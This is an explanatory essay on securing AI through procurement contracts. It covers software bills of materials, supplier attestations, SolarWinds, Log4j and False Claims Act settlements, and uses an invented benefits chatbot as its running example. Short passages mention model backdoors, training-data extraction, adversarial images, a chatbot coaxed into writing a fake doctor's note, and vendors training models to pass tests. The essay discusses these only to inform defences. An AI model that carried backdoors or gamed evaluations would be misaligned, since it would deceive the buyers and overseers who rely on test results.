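# Requiring Secure AI Design Through Procurement: Undefined Terms, Undisclosed Components and Unknown Vulnerabilities

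## What a buyer can require, and what an AI system is made of

Secure AI procurement means using purchasing contracts to require suppliers to build AI systems securely. A benefits agency buying a chatbot, or a hospital buying software to read scans, can specify in the contract how the supplier must design the product, where its components may come from and what the supplier must disclose about them. Such a term is an upstream requirement, meaning a duty in a contract or in law that covers how a supplier designs, builds and sources a product before the buyer receives it. Most upstream security requirements rest on a principle called secure by design, under which the maker builds security in from the start rather than leaving it to the customer. Governments developed such requirements for ordinary software after 2018, using lists of components and signed statements. Since 2023 they have been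 trying to extend these requirements to AI, which is harder.

### Why buyers turn to contracts

The standard explanation, given in Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), borrows the economist George Akerlof's used-car market. Suppose a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. If buyers offer the average, $1,500, nobody with a good car will sell, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls to about $1,000. Anderson and Moore argue that software buyers likewise can't see how secure a product is, so they won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to invest in it. They add that vendors often don't know how secure their own software is either. A contract can oblige a supplier to share what it knows, but it helps much less when the supplier doesn't know.

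Buyers also tend to bear the harm. Anderson and Moore give card fraud as an example. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could mostly avoid paying by insisting that their cash machines were secure. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless.

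AI vendors' standard terms leave buyers closer to the British customers. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites figures from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts, showing that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability while only 38% cap the customer's. Only 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would comply with its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary software sold as an online service. Mack describes the data only as a sampling of contracts, so the exact gap may not be representative. Still, a buyer who signs the vendor's form can expect to pay for most failures.

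A large enough buyer can insist on its own terms. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts US federal contracts at over $760 billion a year. AI awards came to $3.3 billion in 2022, well under 1% of that, so the government's leverage comes mostly from everything else it buys from companies such as Microsoft and Google. Companies that change their practices to win federal work often make the same changes in their commercial business, which helped to make the US government's cybersecurity framework a de facto standard abroad. Many public buyers don't use this leverage, however. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), agencies rarely ask AI-specific questions when purchasing, and may never ask about access to training data, the examples from which a model learns.

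### The forms a requirement can take

Seven forms of requirement recur below. They differ mostly in the evidence a buyer would need to show that the supplier had broken them.

The contract may require the supplier to follow a process, such as reviewing all code before release or logging every change to the training data. Evidence of a breach is then mostly in the supplier's records and on its premises. The finished product seldom shows that a review was skipped or that an account had access it should not have had. The US Department of Defense therefore grades its confidence in a supplier's cybersecurity by how closely the supplier has been examined. Confidence is low if the supplier assessed itself, medium if officials read its security plan and interviewed it, and high if they checked on site.

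Close inspection costs money, so buyers often settle for an attestation, a supplier's signed statement that it follows stated practices, normally without independent inspection. To show a breach, the buyer has to prove the statement false, which in practice takes an audit, a whistleblower or an incident. Schoemaker cites a 2022 survey of 300 US defence suppliers in which 70% claimed compliance based on their own assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. But self-assessment is less expensive. A draft defence rule put its yearly cost at about $14,300 per company, compared with $37,000 for outside assessment and certification. After industry objected to near-universal audits, the defence department cut the number of vendors that would need one from 221,286 to 78,085. Schoemaker advises reserving audits for riskier AI systems, which seems right, though buyers would still have to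 trust suppliers' statements about the rest.

A requirement to disclose components is more concrete. The supplier lists what is in the product, and any unlisted component is a breach. A buyer can check the list by scanning software it holds, but it cannot scan a model it reaches only over the internet. A scan would also miss datasets used in training, which leave no file in the delivered product. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), a US law firm's guide for manufacturers, suggests escrow, review by an outside security firm, or tiered disclosure under stricter confidentiality when a vendor cannot disclose directly. It also recommends flow-down, a contractor's duty to put the buyer's terms into its contracts with its own suppliers.

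A buyer can show breach most easily when the product has to pass a test, because the buyer can run the test again and show that the score falls short. But vendors may pick tests that favour their products. Sanchez-Graells, in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, quotes the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, which heard from vendors that competitors choose whichever metric gives the highest number. Not all buyers have the technical knowledge to object. Even an honest test can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, warns that results before deployment do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use.

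Some contracts ban components from certain sources, such as a named company or country. A download record, a licence file or a matching hash can reveal a breach. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so it can identify exact copies of a banned model but not models derived from it. A supplier that trains a banned model a little further has a new file with a new hash. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student's file need not contain any part of the teacher's.

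Duties to report incidents apply after delivery, but a supplier has to set up its monitoring beforehand to meet them. Comparing the date in the supplier's internal logs with the date it told the buyer shows whether it reported late, provided the buyer hears of the incident at all. What counts as an incident also needs defining for AI. A cyber incident usually involves an attacker, but Schoemaker points out that an AI incident can be a model working as its makers intended and still treating people unfairly, so a clause borrowed from cybersecurity would not cover it.

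Finally, the supplier can accept liability. Warranties give the buyer a remedy if the system does not perform as promised, and indemnities protect it from bearing certain liabilities itself (Business Law Today, 2024). The buyer must show harm and link it to something the vendor promised. Foley's example is a manufacturer's inspection tool that starts missing defects on a production line after the vendor updates the model. The cause might be ordinary drift, corrupted training data, a tampered model file, a vulnerable open-source library or an undisclosed outside service. Without records of the components and their history, the manufacturer can't tell which, and the liability clause may give it little protection. The usefulness of liability terms therefore depends partly on disclosure.

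### An invented example: the benefits chatbot

Suppose an agency buys a chatbot that advises the public on benefits. It signs one contract with an integrator, a software firm that assembles products from its own and other people's parts. The chatbot has five parts. One is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model does) but not the training data or code. The integrator has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the agency's past letters.

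| Part | Who made it | What the maker can know | What the maker cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | The integrator | Its own code and how the parts connect | The inside of parts it bought or downloaded |
| Serving library, which loads the model and runs it | Volunteers and company engineers who publish the source code | The code and the packages it declares | Who uses it, and with which models |
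| Fine-tuned language model | An AI developer trained the base model; the integrator fine-tuned it | Developer: the original data and methods. Integrator: the letters and settings it used | Developer: what others do with the weights. Integrator: the original training data |
| Search index of official guidance | The integrator, using a small downloaded model that turns text into numbers | Which pages it indexed, and when | How the downloaded model was trained |
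| Moderation model, which screens messages for abuse | A company that runs it on its own servers | Its own model, and when it changes | What the chatbot does with the verdicts |

When a claimant types a question, the application sends it to the moderation company, looks up relevant passages in the index, and gives the question and passages to the language model, which the serving library runs. Five or more organisations contribute to the single answer the claimant sees. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes how each actor in such a chain can usually see and control only what it manages directly.

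Through flow-down clauses, the agency can bind the integrator and, if the integrator has the bargaining power, the moderation company. But its contract cannot oblige the library's maintainers or the base model's developer to answer questions, because they published their files under a licence and sold nothing to anyone in the chain.

Each row depends on a longer software supply chain. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides this chain into four layers: software that gathers and cleans data, software that trains models on the data, software that combines models with other parts and serves them to users, and the operating systems, drivers and build tools that all of these share. The 48 open-source projects measured in the paper, all in production use, declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Counting indirect dependencies, they pull in 11,508 packages,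 with roughly 392 million lines of code in all. The size matters because attackers may need only one weak package. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the build system of LiteLLM, an open-source AI library, to publish a release that stole users' cloud credentials.

Packages at least declare what they depend on, but models and datasets often don't. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, hosts more than two million models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work that found dependencies among language models are often implicit and poorly tracked. Dependencies among datasets are even harder to trace. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 2,406 datasets and could find related upstream or downstream collections for only 68. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen and colleagues,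 2026), relations between the companies involved are also thinly documented. A problem in the data can therefore spread further than anyone can trace. In December 2023, researchers found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples, and nobody could list all the image generators that developers had derived from it.

The moderation model raises a different problem because its owner can replace it without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Its owner had published no changelog, and users could not return to the earlier version. If the moderation model changed in a similar way, the agency's acceptance tests would no longer describe the chatbot in use.

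### Training, weights and what reading them reveals

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Lai and Spring argue that AI is a type of software and that the usual security practices apply to it. This is plainly right for the chatbot's web application and serving library. The comparison fits the language model less well, and Lai and Spring acknowledge that some assurance problems are specific to AI.

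A language model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. Roughly, the model predicts a piece of text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Fine-tuning continues the process from the pre-trained weights with a much smaller set of examples, in this case the agency's letters. It can change all the weights, as the integrator's did, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on file that works properly only with the exact base model it was trained with.

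A reviewer can find the line of code that makes the web application refuse claims above an income limit. If the language model tells claimants with savings that they needn't bother applying, the reviewer has no such line to find, because no one wrote that rule. The tendency lies in the combined effect of a very large number of weights. Cesarano and Monperrus write that people can infer what scripts and configuration files do by inspecting them, but cannot do the same for trained weights.

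An agency also cannot verify how a model was made by rebuilding it. With ordinary software, an independent party can sometimes compile the source code again and check that the result matches the delivered file bit for bit. But two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines give different weights, because small variations in the order and rounding of calculations compound over millions of steps, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the delivered model was made differently. A matching hash proves that the agency received the file the integrator sent, but not how that file was made.

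Researchers disagree about whether people will learn to read weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls the original hope of making networks readable, much as programmers turn compiled programs back into source code. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the research company Goodfire, Cammarata thinks this is much closer than most of the field believed. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, suggest that roughly 90% of its units have one main function and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters notes that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

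Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks fully. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on narrower practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Even if Cammarata is right, a buyer would get something like a glossary of the network's parts. The chatbot's answer to a claimant whose circumstances appear in none of the old letters depends on how those parts combine, and for now the practical way to find out what it will say is mostly to run it.

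Anyone drafting upstream requirements for AI therefore runs into three obstacles:

1. Key terms, "secure by design" among them, have no agreed meaning, so buyer and supplier can disagree in good faith about whether a product complies.
2. Suppliers often cannot or will not say what went into a model, because they never had the information or because they treat it as a trade secret.
3. Nobody can yet count the flaws in a trained model, so a supplier that reports none may simply not have found them.

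## 2018 to 2022: Ingredients lists and signed promises for ordinary software

US officials spent several years writing upstream requirements for ordinary software, starting with disclosure, before anyone tried to write them for AI. In 2018 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, started hosting meetings where people from across the software industry worked out how a supplier should list its product's contents. This list, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), is a machine-readable record of the product's software components and how they depend on one another. NTIA only hosted the meetings, and suppliers were free to ignore the results.

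The SolarWinds attack made the matter urgent. In September 2019, intruders whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence broke into the systems of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. Early in 2020 they inserted malicious code into Orion during the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program. SolarWinds signed the result as genuine, and around 18,000 customers downloaded it as a routine update. An SBOM would not have exposed the malicious code, because it was inside SolarWinds's own component, which the list would have shown under its usual name and version. A hash would not have helped either, because SolarWinds would have computed it from the tampered file.

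The SolarWinds attack came to light in December 2020, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 the following May. *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, cites a White House fact sheet that presents the order as a direct response to incidents like SolarWinds. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), compares an SBOM to the list of ingredients on food packaging. It gave the Commerce Department 60 days to decide what an SBOM must contain. It also directed NIST, the US standards institute, to write guidance on secure development, including separate build environments and signed attestations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, was to make agencies follow that guidance.

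The order also planned a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Once the clause was final, agencies would remove products that did not comply from several kinds of standing contract. This would probably have given the order most of its force, but the rulemaking stalled. In mid-2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* said the order was still not fully implemented and federal contract rules were outstanding.

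### What an SBOM has to contain

The Commerce Department met its deadline. In July 2021 the Department of Commerce, in *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), set out the minimum elements, meaning what a bill of materials should contain to count as one. They include seven fields for each component. For the benefits chatbot's serving library, the entry might look like this (the library's name and details are invented):

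| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | The Modelhost project |
| Component name | modelhost |
| Version | 2.3.1 |
| Other unique identifier | `pkg:pypi/modelhost@2.3.1` |
| Dependency relationship | Included in the benefits chatbot |
| Author of the SBOM data | The integrator |
| Timestamp | 3 March 2022, 14:05 UTC |

The identifier combines the site that distributes the package (here PyPI, the main one for Python), the package's name and its version, so software can determine which of several similarly named packages the integrator meant.

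The supplier must deliver the list in one of three standard formats and issue a new one with every release. The list must name at least the top-level components, in enough detail for someone to trace their dependencies. Where the supplier lacks information, it must mark the gap as a "known unknown". A blank under "dependencies" could mean that the library has none or that nobody checked, so readers should assume the list is incomplete unless its author says otherwise.

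The minimum elements left some useful information optional, including a hash for each component and the stage of development at which the supplier made the list. The Department of Commerce asked less of online services, recommending that cloud providers, in the short run, only assert that they keep an SBOM internally. The agency would therefore get only a promise that a list exists for the chatbot's moderation model, which runs on another company's servers. The minimum elements remained the US reference point until a revision in 2026.

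### Looking up a flaw

The main security use of an SBOM is to find out whether a product contains a known vulnerability, a flaw that someone has recorded publicly. Most such records carry a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public register. For the serving library, the lookup works like this:

1. The agency's scanning tool reads the component's name and version from the SBOM: modelhost 2.3.1.
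2. It uses the identifier to make sure that it has the right modelhost.
3. It searches for matching CVE records. Suppose one describes a flaw in every version from 2.0 up to, but not including, 2.3.4. Version 2.3.1 falls in that range, so the tool raises an alert.
4. Someone checks whether an attacker can reach the flaw. Suppose it is in a function that fetches images from web addresses, which an outsider could abuse to read private pages on the agency's network. The chatbot takes only text, so if the integrator has switched that function off, the flaw is there but claimants can't trigger it.
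5. If an attacker can reach the flaw, the integrator installs version 2.3.4, tests the chatbot again and issues a new SBOM.

The fourth step can save a lot of work. The Department of Commerce cites vendor data suggesting that only a fairly small share of vulnerable components cause a security problem where they are installed. A supplier can use a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) to report that a product is "not affected" by a given flaw. But the agency usually can't see how the integrator's code calls the library, so it has to rely on what the integrator reports.

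Five months after the minimum elements appeared, the Log4j flaw showed why buyers wanted such lists. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. Versions of Log4j 2 up to 2.14.1 treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch code from another computer and run it. If a program logged what people typed into its login box, an attacker could take over the server by typing the right string. The flaw, CVE-2021-44228, received the maximum severity score of 10.

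Many organisations had no SBOM to search, and Log4j was often hard to find by hand. A product might contain it as a dependency of a dependency, or packed inside another file, without its maker realising. Operators also had to distinguish log4j-core, the package with the flaw, from log4j-api, which carried the same version numbers but was harmless on its own. Checking whether an attacker could reach the flaw didn't narrow the search much, since few operators could be sure that no outsider's text ever ended up in a log. The first fix, version 2.15.0, was incomplete. The maintainers released 2.16.0 and 2.17.0 before the end of the month, and many operators had to patch again each time. Those who couldn't upgrade could delete the part of the library that did the fetching.

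Even so, Log4j was close to the ideal case for this method. It had a stable name, numbered versions, a record in a public register and, eventually, a fix that people could install. The lookup needs all four, and ordinary software doesn't always have them. The Department of Commerce concedes that names change when companies merge or when programmers split off their own copy of an open-source project. An online service may change daily without showing customers a version number. Old software may have no maintainer left to write a fix.

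The number of known vulnerabilities recorded for a product depends partly on how many people use it and how many researchers examine it, so the Department of Commerce warns that a higher count may mean the software is less risky. An agency that chose a product only because it had the fewest CVE records might get one that nobody had examined.

The lookup works much less well for the chatbot's fine-tuned language model. The integrator trained the model once, for one customer, so a public register is unlikely to list its flaws. And if the model gives bad advice to claimants with savings, there is no single piece to delete that would fix the problem.

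### How far SBOM tools disagree

Suppliers rarely write SBOMs by hand. They run a tool over the code, and the result depends a lot on which tool they pick. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three popular tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, all fairly popular ones from the code-sharing site GitHub. As a reference they used lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package a project installs, whether directly or indirectly. They generated a new lockfile for each project, because developers' own copies may be missing or out of date, and measured the average share of packages that each tool listed:

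| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures look worse than they are because Syft and Trivy usually leave out development dependencies, the packages used to build and test a product but not shipped with it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the software and none of the 4,930 needed only for development. That is defensible if the buyer wants to know what will run on its servers, but a bad choice if the buyer worries about attacks on the build, as in the LiteLLM case. Prado and colleagues think both lists are useful and want the standards to require tools to label each component's purpose, which seems sensible. The tools' policies were also inconsistent. Syft left out development packages for one JavaScript package manager but included them for two others.

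Other differences were plain errors. cdxgen skipped any lockfile in a folder called "examples", and it mistook words in a programmer's comment for a component called "for@license". When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. A buyer could easily take an empty SBOM to mean that the product has no dependencies, which the rule on known unknowns was supposed to prevent.

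Tools also used different names for the same package. In one project, two tools listed a package under its alias, react-dom, while the third used its real name, @hot-loader/react-dom. A search under the wrong name may miss a flaw or find one that belongs to different software. None of the three tools filled in the supplier name, one of the seven required fields, for either language. A supplier that relies on any tool's output alone therefore falls short of the 2021 minimum.

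Tools also differ in the vulnerabilities they find. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine tools examined the same application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies. The tools detected packages differently and consulted different lists of flaws. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes an experiment in which two widely used scanners, Trivy and Grype, reported very different numbers of vulnerabilities even when both received identical SBOMs.

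SBOM tools can easily miss software that someone installed by hand. The serving library might well reach the agency in a container image, a single file that packs a program with everything it needs to run. *Software Dark Matter* cites an analysis of more than 3,500 such images, 51% of which held at least one manually installed package. Prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations, some of which had known vulnerabilities.

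A clause that just says "the supplier shall provide an SBOM" therefore leaves open which kinds of dependency the list must cover and at what stage the supplier must generate it. The agency would do better to specify both. It could also run a second SBOM tool on the software it receives and ask the supplier about any differences between the two lists, although a match wouldn't prove the supplier's list complete.

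### From a framework to a signature

An SBOM lists what is in a product but reveals very little about how carefully the supplier made it. To address that, the government turned to attestation, which relies on signed promises from suppliers. The promises come from a NIST document by Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, which collects established good practice. NIST's web page about the framework, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, sorts the practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. The framework describes outcomes and leaves the methods to the supplier, so that both small and large firms can use it. NIST says it didn't intend the SSDF as a checklist.

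*Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), the OMB memo usually known as M-22-18, required agencies to get a signed self-attestation from the producer before using its software. The rule applied to software developed after 14 September 2022 and to older products once they had a major update. Agencies could demand an outside assessment for critical products. They could also ask for an SBOM, the software's ingredients list, but they didn't have to.

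The memo gave agencies 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and a year for the rest, but the standard form took longer than that to produce. OMB's *M-23-16 Update to M-22-18 Enhancing Software Security* moved the deadlines to three and six months after OMB approved the form. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* page gives the form's release date as 11 March 2024, which was nearly three years after the executive order.

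Under CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), a supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attests that the company "presently makes consistent use" of certain practices. These include building software in separate, protected environments with multi-factor authentication and monitoring, checking for vulnerabilities before each release, and running a programme through which outsiders can report them. The company also attests that it makes a "good-faith effort" to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, and that it keeps records of provenance (where each component came from and who handled it) "to the greatest extent feasible". The signatory attests to all of this only "to the best of my knowledge".

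Some of these hedges are reasonable, because nobody can trace every line of an old open-source package and an unqualified promise to do so would be false when signed. However, they also make it harder to prove that a supplier broke its promise. The build-environment practices are the most relevant to SolarWinds, but a supplier could follow all of them, sign truthfully and still ship tampered software if an attacker got past them.

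The form also leaves out third-party components built into the product, whether open-source or proprietary. If the benefits agency were federal, the integrator's signature would mainly cover its own web application. The integrator would promise to manage vulnerabilities in the serving library, but nobody would attest to how the library's maintainers work. The same would have been true of Log4j inside a product.

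A supplier that can't sign may still make the sale, but it has to list the practices it doesn't follow, explain how it limits the resulting risk and draw up a plan with milestones for fixing the problem. The agency can then decide whether that is good enough, although under the form's instructions the agency must also ask OMB for an extension or waiver.

### What happens if the promise is false

An agency's simplest sanction is to stop using the product, which the form warns may happen if a supplier withholds information. The form also warns that wilfully false statements may be a crime. If the contract repeats the promises, the agency also has the usual remedies for breach, such as demanding a correction, withholding payment or terminating the contract.

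The larger financial threat comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a chief executive who signs without asking anyone is taking a risk. The falsehood must also be material, meaning roughly that it could influence the decision to pay. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any recovery, which gives employees who know the truth a strong reason to come forward.

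The case closest to secure by design involves Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA. In July 2025, the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* announced a settlement over machines the company sold to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The government alleged that Illumina had failed to build security into its software's design and development, had not corrected features that created vulnerabilities, and had falsely said that the software met international and NIST standards. A former director at the company brought the case and received $1.9 million, about 19% of the total. Because Illumina settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

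The government didn't allege that anyone had hacked the machines. The Justice Department argued that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred, according to Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider*, from the law firm Covington. Covington adds that the absence of a breach should still affect whether the government can prove damages, and how large they are. This is encouraging for buyers, because a supplier can lose money over a false promise about design before anyone exploits the flaw.

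A more precise promise is easier to test. LOGZONE, a contractor in Alabama, had to follow a NIST standard for protecting sensitive defence information on its own systems, and the standard comes with a scoring method. The company gave itself a perfect 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors then gave it −170, on a scale that runs down to −203, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. LOGZONE also settled without a finding of liability. Such a stark comparison seems unlikely under the common attestation form, which has no score and relies on good faith and feasibility.

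Neither case tested the form, because Illumina's sales ended before the form existed and LOGZONE's duties concerned its own network rather than a product. Enforcement is also fairly rare. McLean reports in *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory* that the Justice Department recovered $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in 2025. That amount may worry an individual contractor, but it is tiny compared with the government's annual spending on contracts.

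### Does attestation only produce paperwork?

CISA estimated that each response to the attestation form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, including time to gather the data. That isn't long to check how a large company builds its software. A single form can cover everything the company sells, and it stays in force for future versions unless the company tells its customers that its practices have changed. The agency receives no evidence with the form and has no routine way to check it. Defence suppliers' self-assessments have matched outside checks badly, so many attestations are probably too optimistic.

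Defenders can reply that an executive who has to sign the statement, and who risks personal embarrassment and a possible fraud case, has a reason to ask the engineers whether it is true. If it isn't, an employee can compare the company's written claim with its actual practices, much as Illumina's former director did. Letting companies list the practices they don't meet may be even more useful, because the agency learns something it didn't know. But the memo keeps those lists confidential, so buyers outside government don't benefit from them.

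Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about what attestation is for. It works better for punishing false statements than for finding insecure software. None of the settlements shows whether products from companies that signed contain fewer flaws.

An order that President Biden signed in January 2025, in his last week in office, tried to improve the system by asking for evidence along with the signature. According to Forrester's *President Trump Amends Previous Cybersecurity Executive Orders*, suppliers would have sent machine-readable attestations with supporting documents. CISA would have checked these and could have recommended that the Justice Department look at companies whose attestations failed. President Trump removed the scheme in June 2025. Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity* notes that this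 left the older written attestation in place, though the White House later dropped that too.

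## 2023 to 2024: "Secure by design" is extended to AI without an agreed definition

While software suppliers waited for the attestation form, CISA began arguing that the same principles should cover AI. Lai and Spring made the case in the August 2023 post that called AI a type of software. They reasoned that a company selling an AI system owes its customers what any software maker owes them. Some of their requests were concrete: programs that open model files should guard against malicious code in them; AI engineers should give flaws CVE numbers, as other programmers do; and SBOMs should include models and everything they depend on, including data.

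Lai and Spring conceded that some attacks on AI work differently. For example, someone can alter an image slightly so that security camera software fails to detect an object in it. But they thought such attacks mattered mainly once the rest of the system was secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also do it by breaking into the underlying system. That order of priorities is sensible for many products but less convincing for the benefits chatbot, because anyone with a web browser can type to the model without breaking into anything.

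A precise rule can be awkward to apply. Lai and Spring suggested, for example, that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data, because attackers can sometimes extract that data from the model. The integrator fine-tuned the chatbot on the agency's past letters, so under this rule only staff cleared to read those letters could use it. The agency would presumably have to remove personal details from the letters before training, or give up on a public chatbot.

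### What the official documents asked for

In October 2023, CISA (2023) and its partners extended their general Secure by Design guidance to makers of AI systems and models. The next month, CISA and its British counterpart, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed (CISA, 2023). The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. In Reed Smith's summary, the first action under secure design is to raise staff awareness of threats and risks. According to NCSC, following the guidelines will help providers build systems that "function as intended, are available when needed" and don't reveal sensitive data to the wrong people. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called them "a curious collection of common sense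 suggestions". Lai and Spring would probably respond that AI engineers had not been following common-sense security practices.

In July 2024 NIST published more detailed guidance. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Secure Software Development Framework, the basis of the attestation form, to AI model development. It labels each addition a recommendation, a consideration or a note. For example, it recommends that suppliers provide a hash or digital signature for each model and test a model again after retraining it, but it lists disclosing where the training data came from only as something to "consider".

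Booth and colleagues call AI development "still much more of an art than an exact science". Developers can track source code version by version, but a model's weights take their final form only after training, and it is hard to record everything that went into them. Organisations should therefore document whichever parts their secure practices don't cover, much as an SBOM marks known unknowns. Their document is "not a checklist to follow", but a buyer can make it more like one by signing an agreement that specifies which company is responsible for each practice and how that company will attest to it.

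In September 2024, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), the OMB memo usually known as M-24-18, told federal agencies what to put in AI contracts. Its strictest rules covered AI that could affect people's rights or safety, which might well include the benefits chatbot. Agencies had to test these systems with data they chose themselves, and vendors had to give them enough access and time to do it. Where practicable, agencies were to keep the test data from the vendor. A vendor that had seen the data could train its model to pass the test.

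Other parts of the memo were less strict. Agencies "may consider" asking for training logs so that someone could reproduce or verify the training, although a second run would rarely produce identical weights. They should ask for notice before a contractor adds new AI features. They should also consider terms requiring a vendor to restore the previous version of a model if the new one performs worse, which would help if the chatbot's moderation model suddenly changed.

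The table sorts some of the wording by what an auditor could do with it.

| Source | Operative words | What an auditor could mark |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and Spring | Models and data "should be captured" in SBOMs | Pass or fail: the entries exist or they don't |
| NCSC | "function as intended" | An aim, unless someone has written down the intended behaviour |
| Booth and colleagues | "Generate and provide cryptographic hashes or digital signatures" | Pass or fail: the auditor can compute the hash again |
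| Booth and colleagues | "document which data do not have known provenance" | Partly: the auditor can read the document but may not notice what it omits |
| Booth and colleagues | "Scan all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors" | Partly: the auditor can confirm that a scan took place, but not that it found everything |
| Young | Contracts "must not prohibit agencies from disclosing how they conduct testing" | Pass or fail: the auditor can read the contract |
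| Young | Report serious incidents "within 72 hours, or a timely manner" | Partly: each agency decides what counts as serious |
| Young | "Where practicable", document the training procedure | An aim: the vendor can argue that it wasn't practicable |

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The duties that an auditor could mark pass or fail concern files, records and contract terms, while the wording about how the model behaves mostly states an aim.

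### Why the words lose precision

The documents define "secure by design" differently. Lai and Spring quote a definition based on results, under which makers build a product so that it "reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors successfully gaining access" to devices, data and infrastructure. The 2023 guidelines describe a way of working, in which developers attend to security "from the outset and throughout", according to Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023). Booth and colleagues apply the phrase to the design stage, where it means "addressing security requirements and risks during software design". A supplier that addressed security risks during design but still shipped an insecure product would meet Booth and colleagues' definition but not the one Lai and Spring quote. Someone who persuades a chatbot to write a fake doctor's note has not gained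 access to devices, data or infrastructure, so the definition Lai and Spring quote doesn't obviously cover that case.

With ordinary software, people can often settle such arguments by checking what the program was supposed to do. If the chatbot's web application accepts a claim above the income limit, everyone agrees it has a bug. But nobody has written down the right answer to every question a claimant might ask the language model. The agency's old letters are only examples, and some may be wrong. Some AI developers publish documents about how their models ought to behave, but these mostly give principles to weigh, so two careful readers can still disagree about a particular answer.

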